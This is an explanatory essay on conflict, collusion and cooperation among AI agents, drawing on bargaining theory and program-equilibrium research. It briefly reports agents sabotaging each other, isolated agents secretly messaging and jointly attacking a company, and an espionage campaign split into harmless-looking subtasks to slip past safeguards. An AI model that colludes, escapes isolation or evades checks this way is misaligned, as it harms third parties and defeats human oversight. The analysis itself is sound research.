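# Would Powerful AI Systems Fight Each Other, Human Governments or Their Own Members?

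## What is the question, and which AI systems is it about?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, not only by answering questions. Agents increasingly work alongside other agents, and AI safety researchers study whether agents with conflicting aims would settle, fight, or join forces against somebody else. One optimistic, intuitive answer is that sufficiently intelligent systems with fast and precise links to one another would cooperate, because they would see that fighting destroys things they could have divided between them. On this view, if part of the linked group rebelled, the rest would deal with it roughly as a body deals with a rogue cell.

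That answer treats three separate relations as one. The first is between AI systems that have different owners or aims. The second is between AI systems and human governments, which have armies, courts and the power to switch off data centres. The third is between an AI collective (many agents that exchange information and divide work closely enough to act as one body) and a rogue member that pursues its own aim against the collective's rules or goal.

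Peace in one of these relations doesn't imply peace in the others. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa and largely avoided war with each other over it, but the agreement did nothing to protect the people who lived there. The ways of keeping the peace also differ. Two AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code before they make a deal, but they can't inspect a government this way. A collective can read a rogue member's messages and perhaps its memory, but the members that do the policing (detecting, restraining or removing the rogue) may have the same fault that made it go wrong. Order inside a collective also helps it do whatever it is doing, including harm. If a group of agents is breaking into a company's computers, a member that stops and tells a person would be the rogue.

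### Agents, instances and goals

Most of the agents in question are built around a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how they work. The model plans a step, then software called the harness turns the plan into an action and feeds the result back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats. Other software, called the scaffold, supplies tools and memory. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop, and Reid and colleagues don't count it as an agent.

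Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, its weights. Anyone who has the weights can run many copies of the model, and each running copy is called an instance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that copying a model costs so little compared with training it that a developer can spread the cost of one training run over millions of instances. Instances of one model share everything that training put into the weights. They differ in context, meaning the instructions, documents, messages and record of earlier steps that each one is working from. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states that only context, scaffolding and the underlying model distinguish one agent from another.

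An AI system's goal can depend a good deal on its context. When a chess program plays against itself, each copy tries to win for the color it is playing. In a messier case, Anthropic's researchers gave three instances of the same Claude model the job of rewriting one piece of server software, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The instances soon treated each other as saboteurs and resorted to sabotage themselves.

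The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists possible advantages of digital minds. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*, one is that copies could have well-aligned goals simply because they are copies. This could happen if the goal is stored in the weights and concerns the state of the world. Three instances that all wanted whatever suits the software's owner would have had a reason to stop and ask which language the owner preferred. But if each instance's working goal is the sentence in its own prompt, identical weights don't give them a shared goal.

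Identical weights do make instances behave alike in similar contexts. In one Anthropic run, 30 agents started at once and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, which was harmless. But Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that misbehaviour can spread across instances in the same way, so that when something in the context tips one instance into pursuing a bad goal, others are likely to follow. This is a correlated failure, in which many agents go wrong together because they share weights, training or surroundings. The comparison with a body fits such failures poorly, because in a body a few rogue cells face a large healthy majority.

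### How closely the agents are linked

The most loosely connected systems are separate agents that meet, such as a shopper's agent haggling with a shop's agent. They have different owners and no shared memory, and they start with little reason to trust each other.

Agents in an organisation are more closely connected because they share a task and a channel for messages. Often one agent, the orchestrator, assigns work to subagents. Each agent still has its own context, so it can have information or instructions that the others lack. These differences alone can put it at odds with the group.

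A merged system, whose parts read and write a single memory, would be even more tightly integrated. *Superintelligence 5* lists shared memory among the abilities that some digital minds could have and people lack. Whether such a system counts as one party or several is partly a matter of definition, but one of its parts could still go wrong, and we would still need to ask who restrains that part. Today's agent teams are organisations, and fully merged systems are mostly theoretical.

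How closely agents are linked is separate from who governs them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by governance. A single organisation may control every agent, several organisations may bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure where nobody is in charge. Even a single owner doesn't always decide how tightly its agents are linked. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave each other messages, and some of them attacked another company together.

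Linking agents also changes what the group can do and how safe it is. Anderson points out that a group need not have the safety properties of its members. A team might resist correction or shutdown by people even if each agent in it would accept both, and it may have dangerous abilities that no member has alone. Hackers have already exploited this difference between a group and its members. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude instances then carried out. Anthropic's safeguards missed the campaign because they checked the subtasks separately.

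### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by how far the agents' objectives coincide and by whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a bad joint outcome among agents whose goals are compatible. For example, drivers can safely keep left or keep right, provided that everyone does the same. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, which was already an old model at the time. They trained one copy on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Because the experimenters created the conflict deliberately, the failure rate is weak evidence of how often such conflicts would happen by accident.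 The experiment does show that agents with the same goal can fail to achieve it if they follow different conventions.

Conflict is action against another party that leaves both worse off than a settlement they could have reached. Lawsuits and wars are the usual cases. Hammond and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any outcome among agents with partly different aims where some alternative would have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. Their example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If everyone's assistant does this, the restaurants are fully booked but half empty, and the whole town is worse off even though nobody has attacked anybody.

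Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms people outside the group or breaks the rules set for the agents. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study that found adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets without a monopoly. They take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up together, at motorists' expense.

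The optimistic answer is most convincing for miscoordination. Agents with the same goal have no reason to lie to one another, so one can announce what it will do and the others can adjust. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They don't expect this of conflict and collusion, because those problems come from what the agents stand to gain, and more capable agents may be better at getting it.

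The remedies also interfere with each other. Anderson warns that training agents to defer to a group makes large-scale collusion more likely, and that training them in competition may teach them to exploit and overpower their rivals.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950, partly explains why two agents would fight even if both can see that fighting is wasteful. Suppose that agents A and B work on the same server. Each can leave the other's files alone (cooperate) or sabotage them (defect). They choose at the same time and will never meet again. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

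| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

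An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In this game, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

Both agents know the whole table and would prefer the top left cell, so extra intelligence alone doesn't get them to it. Their situation has to change. They might meet repeatedly, so that defecting now hurts them later. Or they might be able to make a credible commitment, which is a promise that the other side has good reason to believe.

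AI agents may also face near copies of themselves, which people rarely do. Hammond and colleagues describe how an agent might then reason: the other will probably choose as I do, so if I cooperate, it will probably cooperate too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning superrationality in 1983. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 2*p* on average, and defecting is worth *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*. Cooperating is worth more when *p* is greater than 3/4.

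Decision theorists disagree about whether this is sound. Some object that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so A still gains a point by defecting, whatever B is about to do. Similar agents may also all make the same bad choice. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them talk, the agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

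### From one superintelligence to teams of agents

The question was raised before today's AI agents existed. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought one would more likely than not form eventually, and that its main advantage would be that it could solve coordination problems such as arms races.

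The opposite is a multipolar scenario, where no single agent takes over the world. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 17* explain, drawing on Bostrom's book, that this is harder to analyse because a forecast also has to cover how the agents interact. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) draws the same contrast between a single AI controlling everything and a more or less stable balance among several.

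Bostrom's book calls a powerful group a collective superintelligence, which the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry defines as many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind across many general fields. Such a group could be one power among several in a multipolar world, or it could be the singleton. Bostrom stressed that a singleton may contain a great variety of agents with their own goals. So if one system wins outright, it has no rival AIs left to fight, but its own members could still turn against it. Bostrom supposed that surveillance and mind control might let a singleton hold off internal challenges forever. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* considers software copies of human brains. It argues that although such copies would diverge after copying, evolutionary pressure would favour groups of related copies whose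 members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

The subject became practical in 2026, because labs began to run agents in large teams. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and a virtual machine each, and set them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. This comparison overstates the team's advantage, because the team processed about four times as much text and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the directories to which the separate agents were confined. Inside those directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws for the amount of text processed. Still, only 12 flaws were found by both methods, and the agents in the team built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

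Agents did less well when their work depended on each other. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to write a computer game, and the games were bad. Agents running older models often made conflicting changes, then abandoned them. Agents running two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

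Labs have started to train models for this kind of work. Anderson says the only such training publicly known so far is for subagents under an orchestrator, but expects larger and more complex forms to follow because the commercial incentives are strong. Reid and colleagues expect more and more agents to deal with the agents of customers, suppliers and strangers, where no single organisation's controls cover both sides.

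## Why would capable agents fight when fighting costs them both?

Two agents in the prisoner's dilemma have no chance to strike a deal before they act. In most real disputes, the two sides have time to negotiate, which makes fighting harder to explain. The political scientist Fearon (1995) set out this puzzle for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree at the start on whatever division the war would end in.

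Fearon argues that the usual explanations for war don't show why the two sides couldn't find a settlement they both preferred to fighting. No world government stops states from attacking, and a state may expect to gain more from a war than it loses, but these facts only explain why war can look attractive.

Fearon's analysis covers only rational leaders who take the losses from war into account. Real leaders may be irrational, or may leave soldiers and citizens to suffer the losses. An AI agent might likewise cause damage that falls on others, which would give it less reason to settle.

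### The bargaining range

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, both want a prize worth 100, such as a supply of computing time, which they can divide as they like. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 whoever wins. On average, fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B.

A prefers any share above 50 to a fight. B prefers any share above 30 to a fight, so it will accept any division that gives A less than 70. Every division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both of them than fighting. These divisions are the bargaining range.

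The range is 20 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs. If the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and the two sides' costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Making A stronger moves the range up but doesn't close it, so unequal strength doesn't by itself cause war. It can make the peace very lopsided, though. If A won 95% of the time, B would rather surrender the whole prize than fight for it.

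Whenever fighting is costly, there is a range of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting. Explaining a war therefore requires identifying what stops the two sides from finding such a settlement or keeping to it.

### Private information

Now suppose B doesn't know how strong A is. A may be weak and win half the time, or strong and win 80% of the time. B thinks the two are equally likely. Fighting still costs each side 10, so a weak A will accept 40 or more, while a strong A will accept only 70 or more. (Assume that A accepts an offer exactly as good as fighting.) B can make one offer.

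| B offers | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **70** | A accepts, B keeps 30 | A accepts, B keeps 30 | 30 |
| **40** | A accepts, B keeps 60 | A fights, B expects 10 | 35 |

B does better on average with the low offer, so it accepts an even chance of war. The low offer remains the better choice as long as B puts the chance that A is strong below 60%. If A is strong, the two fight, even though any division that gave A between 70 and 90 would have been better for both.

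B makes the same sensible offer whether A is weak or strong, so an observer cannot predict from B's reasoning which disputes will end in war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that this makes explaining an individual war much like explaining why a coin landed heads.

Asking A about its strength doesn't help. A weak A that passed for strong would get 70 instead of 40, so both types would call themselves strong. Fearon proves, for a similar model, that an announcement with no direct consequences for the side making it generally changes neither the other side's demand nor the risk of war. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who had expected Russia to bluster. A signal is convincing only if a weak side wouldn't want to send it. Mobilising an army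 can work, but it also makes war more likely.

Even a side that could prove its strength may have reason to hide it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses and a plan for exploiting them. Explaining the plan might have won concessions, but it would also have helped Russia counter the plan. An AI system whose strength lay in an undiscovered software flaw would face the same problem, because an opponent who saw the proof could patch the flaw.

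*Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a general form of this difficulty. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but after inspecting it, the buyer already has it. Both sides could gain from sharing what they know if each could promise not to exploit what it learned.

### Commitment problems

Two sides that know everything about each other can still go to war if one of them can't commit to keeping a promise. Suppose two rivals, D and R, divide a prize worth 100 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war takes both prizes. D is declining, so it would win with probability 0.7 if it fought now but only 0.2 if it waited. R proposes how to divide each prize, and a war costs each side 10.

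War now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to D. To keep the peace, R can give D the entire first prize, worth 100. But in the second period D could expect only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 from fighting, so R will concede only 10 then. Peace is therefore worth at most 110 to D, and D attacks because war is worth more.

R would like to prevent this war, which would leave it with 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50. If R could bind itself to hand over 40 in the second period, D would get 140 and R would get 60, each 10 more than from a war. Any binding promise above 30 and below 50 would leave both better off. But without a way to bind itself, R will do better by breaking the promise when the time comes, and D knows it. Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a case fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and needn't fear an attack.

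In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out how large the shift in power has to be to cause war. R will never accept less than it could get by fighting, however the two sides bargain. In the second period that is 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, so D could get no more than 30, even if it made the last offer. D's total would then be 130, the same as its payoff from war. If D's chance of winning fell to 0.1, the most it could get later would be 20, and it would attack no matter who made the offers.

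Powell argues that, in general, bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus that peace saves. The speed of change therefore matters a great deal. If one AI system slowly overtook another, the two could adjust their terms step by step, but they might not manage it if a new model put one of them far ahead overnight. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining model to a contest between AI and humanity.

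An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. In the earlier example with a single prize of 100, A might win 75% of the time if it strikes first and 45% of the time if B does. Since each side loses 10 by fighting, a surprise attack is worth 65 to A and 45 to B. Each needs at least that much to be content with peace, but the two amounts add up to 110, so no division of the prize satisfies both.

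Fearon compares states facing a first-strike advantage to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because the victim can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out peace. The European powers had the same weapons before July 1914 without attacking each other. Such advantages more plausibly narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and make the other causes of war more dangerous.

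A concession can shift power. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they didn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Giving up computing capacity could have a similar effect for AI systems, since a system that gives some up may have less to bargain with later.

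Private information can make a commitment problem worse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI. The state knows whether it would use the advantage to override its rival's sovereignty, but the rival doesn't. Even a state with no such intention may therefore face a preventive attack unless it can show that it will hold back.

### Indivisible stakes

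The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, a prize that could not be divided. Fearon accepts that such a prize could make war rational but doubts that this explains many wars. The side that doesn't get it can usually get money or a concession on another issue instead. The parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts.

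Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose that A and B can't divide their prize of 100, so they hold a lottery that A wins with probability 0.6. The lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from war, so both prefer it. But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing, while fighting would still give it an expected 50. The lottery prevents war only if both sides can commit in advance to accepting the result.

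### Incompatible demands and the wish to harm

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, apply Fearon's analysis to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human-level abilities. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the part of that work that classifies the causes, Clifton keeps private information and the inability to commit from Fearon's analysis, and adds miscoordination, which includes incompatible commitments, and preferences that make conflict attractive in itself.

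In an appendix, Clifton divides the causes of costly conflict by whether they can operate when each agent correctly predicts the other's strategy. Even with correct predictions, agents may fight because they have private information, cannot commit, or want an indivisible prize and have no way to draw lots for it. They might also settle into a bad equilibrium although a better one exists, but Clifton thinks this unlikely. Two other causes require an agent to be unsure or wrong about what the other will do. One is miscoordination, and the other is an odd case where an agent refuses to cooperate because it expects the other to punish cooperation. Clifton argues informally that the list is complete for agents that maximise expected value, apart from a few implausible exceptions.

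Incompatible commitments can cause a war even when all promises are binding and both sides know each other's strength. In the first example, A and B could settle anywhere between 50 and 70. Suppose A binds itself to reject anything below 65 at the same moment that B binds itself to concede no more than 55. Each gambled that the other would be more flexible, but neither can back down, so they fight. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that coordination failures are especially likely in bargaining because each side prefers a different efficient outcome.

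*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies a partial remedy. One of its examples is a version of Chicken, the game where two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If neither swerves, each scores −9. If only one swerves, that driver scores 1 and the other scores 5. Two drivers who both expect to win won't agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves.

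The two drivers could still agree to play a substitute game with the same strategic structure but milder results. A side payment raises the loser's score from 1 to 3, while the winner still gets 5. They also commit in advance that if both hold course, chance will decide whether they crash or both swerve, which raises the average score in that case from −9 to −2. Neither driver has to give up the hope of winning, so both can accept the switch whatever they expect to happen. The switch makes a clash less destructive but doesn't rule it out, and it works only if the drivers can make binding agreements before they play.

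A preference for harming the other side narrows the bargaining range. Suppose A and B each care only about the margin between their own score and the other's. Each would lose 10 in a war, but these equal losses don't change the margin. The range from 50 to 70 therefore shrinks to a single point, 60, where both are indifferent between settling and fighting. If each subtracts only half of the other's score from its own, the range runs from about 57 to 63.

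Training could produce such preferences. Clifton points out that selecting agents for outscoring their opponents rewards them for giving up some of their own score to lower someone else's. Another possibility is an unforgiving agent, which would rather punish its opponent forever than accept any settlement but its favourite. Clifton thinks it unlikely that an agent would see no downside to conflict. Milder versions of these preferences matter more, because they narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which leaves less room for error when the sides are also uncertain about each other or unable to commit.

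### Which causes shrink with intelligence?

Clifton assumes rational agents and so leaves out plain miscalculation, the cause of fighting that intelligence should reduce most. Suppose A thinks it would win 80% of the time, while B puts A's chance at 50%. A holds out for 70 and B will concede at most 60, so no deal is acceptable to both. With these costs, this happens whenever A's estimate of its own chances is more than 20 percentage points above B's estimate of them.

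Fearon attributes such disagreements to private information or limited reasoning, since fully rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. Limited reasoning may be the more common cause. Fearon knew of no clear case where a leader took an opponent's tough stance as evidence that the opponent would fight better than expected, although a rational leader should. Better reasoners would presumably make this mistake less often.

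Experiments with AI negotiators support part of this. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models in which only the buyer knew the demand for a product. The weakest tier of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the strongest tier never did.

The strongest models stopped accepting bad deals, but they didn't settle faster. They took 3.25 rounds on average, compared with 2.75 for the weakest and a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. When Liang and Xu counted each extra round as a loss, the delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the available value across all the models.

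Some of the loss from private information would remain even with perfect reasoning. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each keep their limit price secret. Without an outside subsidy, no voluntary trading scheme can both give the two sides reason to be honest and guarantee every trade that would benefit them both. In the paper's 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, even the strongest left some gains unrealised. The most successful model opened with aggressive prices and conceded gradually. It made the most deals as well as the best ones, so hard bargaining doesn't always end in breakdown.

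Understanding the other side isn't enough to prevent fighting either. The language models tested in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) described their partners' preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better agreements as a result. That may be a weakness of those particular models. But even if an agent reasons well, its rival's private information about its own strength can still cause a war unless the rival can safely prove that strength.

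AI systems might be able to reveal only the information needed to reach a deal. Clifton suggests that two agents could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have the copies report only that information. If agents can disclose information on condition that the other side commits to an agreement, an efficient equilibrium always exists. Such inspection may not be feasible for very complex systems, since the only way to learn how willing one is to fight might be to run simulations of it that take a lot of computing power.

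More information can also make fighting more likely. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs a game where an AI adviser knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can tell the attacker. Because the adviser would report that a strong defender is strong, the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. A weak defender would be better off if the adviser could commit to staying silent in both cases. In Powell's reading of 1939, Britain moved closer to war as it became more certain of Hitler's aims, because it learned that he was an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy.

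Better reasoning helps even less with commitment problems. In the example above, D attacks because it correctly predicts R's later behaviour. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had language models play a repeated game with payoffs ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, where an attack by either side ended the game. When Chupilkin told the models that the game would last exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in war. Several models reasoned backwards that attacking is best in the last round, so there is no reason to hold back in the ninth, and so on to the first. When the number of rounds was unknown, 65% of games ended in war, and letting the models exchange non-binding messages cut this to 42.5%.

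Across all versions of Chupilkin's game, GPT-5 went to war in 96.3% of games and the smaller GPT-5 Mini in 75%. This compares only one pair of models, both since superseded, so it's weak evidence that greater ability makes agents more warlike. Anthropic's Sonnet went to war in only 32.5% of games, which suggests that a model's training matters at least as much as its size. Still, GPT-5's higher rate counts against the idea that better reasoning alone makes agents peaceful.

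Clifton accepts that AGIs may be much better than people at making credible commitments, which would remove many of these problems, but argues that this ability might come too late. Systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another or build successors that are bound to keep a treaty. A system in a close race may also be unwilling to spend time making itself more transparent if that would let its rival pull ahead.

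The ability to commit also doesn't solve the problem of incompatible commitments, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. A small improvement in this ability could even do harm, because agents whose threats are more credible may make more of them and end up carrying more of them out. Greater intelligence gives a spiteful agent no reason to stop wanting to harm others. Clifton proposes finding and removing the training environments that reward spite.

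## Could AIs make binding promises that people cannot?

In the earlier example of a declining side D and a rising side R, a binding promise by R to hand over 40 later would have prevented a war, but R could not make one. States are often in this position because no court can enforce their promises. AI systems might not need a court. Because an AI system is software, another system could in principle read it, work out what it will do, and only then decide whether to trust it. The best argument that AIs would avoid war with each other depends on this possibility.

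*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that an unconditional promise to cooperate isn't enough in the prisoner's dilemma. If player A binds itself to cooperate whatever happens, player B still does better by defecting. Each player has to promise to cooperate on condition that the other has made a matching promise, and each has to be able to check the other's promise.

### Programs that read each other

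In 2004, the game theorist Tennenholtz described a game where each player writes a program to play for them. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program follows the rule "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect." Suppose both players submit it in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The programs match, so both cooperate and, with the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 2. If B submits a different program, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players have no court and no future dealings.

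*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and explains why it is fragile. Two CliqueBots will defect against each other if their text differs by a single space or if they are written in different programming languages. A population of such programs would consist of small groups, each defecting against everyone outside it. A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of every one in advance.

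A's program could also run B's program to find out what it does. But if B's program does the same, A simulates B simulating A, and so on without end, so neither reaches a decision.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues replace the comparison of texts with a search for a mathematical proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot can't prove that a program will cooperate when that program is going to defect.

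Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. By the theorem, a proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The system can prove this conditional from FairBot's code, because a proof of P would cause both programs to cooperate.

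Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline why this isn't a vicious circle:

1. Construct a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, both programs will cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for writing such sentences.
2. Suppose that S has a proof. Anyone can check the proof, so it's also provable that S has one. Together, these two facts yield a proof that both programs will cooperate.
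3. The programs cooperate when they find such a proof. So if S has a proof, both cooperate. This is exactly what S states, so we have just proved S.
4. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

This fixes CliqueBot's weakness because FairBot responds to what a program does, regardless of how it is written. Two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and they can even use somewhat different proof systems. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could safely exploit that program, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a defect. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits the unconditional cooperator.

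A real computer can't search through infinitely many proofs. Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two FairBots still cooperate if each checks only proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have since verified this kind of cooperation with a computer proof checker.

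Critch and colleagues note that the programs will cooperate within a fraction of a second if both start with the proof of the theorem itself, rather than trying every possible proof in alphabetical order, which would take far too long. However, the proof depends on the details of both programs, so verification takes more work the more they differ.

Human organisations might copy part of this. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions, each with a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. Each inspects the other's rules, culture and staff, and then both sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement has no legal force, but signing it makes the prediction come true if the inspections were accurate. A culture is harder to inspect than a short program, so software would have an advantage.

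### Revealing strength safely

Reading code could also help with private information. In the earlier example, B risked war by making a low offer because it couldn't tell whether A was weak or strong. A strong A might be unwilling to show evidence that B could use against it.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can attach conditions to what they reveal. For example, A's program could show its evidence only to a program that has already bound itself to give A 75 if A is strong and 45 if A is weak, and to use what it learns for nothing else. Both sides would gain because they would avoid a war. A strong A would get 75 instead of the 70 it expects from war, and a weak A would get 45 instead of 40. B would keep 25 or 55, an average of 40, compared with 35 from making the low offer.

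DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such devices allow an efficient outcome without a mediator. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), also covers cases where full cooperation is possible with conditional disclosure but not with unconditional disclosure.

B still has to convince A that it won't misuse the evidence. *Conditional Recall* suggests using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. An agent running inside could examine the evidence, report whether A is strong, and delete everything else. The hardware can also issue a cryptographic certificate showing which code is running. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, this protection slows language models by less than 7%. But researchers have extracted secrets from such environments,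 for instance by observing how a program uses memory, and a rival with enough at stake might do the same.

### Merging

Two AIs could also end a dispute by becoming one system. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared them to two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but find it harder to make everyone in the larger company serve its owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AIs, because they could build a third AI to pursue the goals of both.

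In 2019, Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The AIs merge by combining their utility functions, the numerical scores each uses to rank possible outcomes. Suppose AI A would have a 60% chance of winning a war against AI B. They could build a successor in a place where both can watch the work, and design it to spend 60% of their joint resources on A's goal and 40% on B's. They could then transfer their resources to it in small steps and shut down, so that neither would be around to break the deal.

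Merging solves the problem of enforcement, but A and B still have to agree on the shares and on everything else about the successor. If A lets people switch it off and B doesn't, the successor can't be like both. Today's language models have no explicit utility function that anyone could combine with another, so merging in Dai's sense remains a proposal for future systems.

### Making conflict less destructive

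Disagreement about shares is a general problem. In program games, almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee alone can be an equilibrium. This leaves many possible binding deals, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that the players may be unable to choose one if they disagree about what would happen without a deal.

A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement. It changes how a dispute plays out so that no side ends up worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The milder version of Chicken described earlier is one example. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with two fictional countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, which both want an oil-rich desert. Each can send its army to demand the desert, or keep the army at home for defence and let the other country have the desert.

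| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also have no armies and send only their leaders to make demands. If both leaders demanded the desert, there would be no war, and each country would get 1. But an armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both raise armies.

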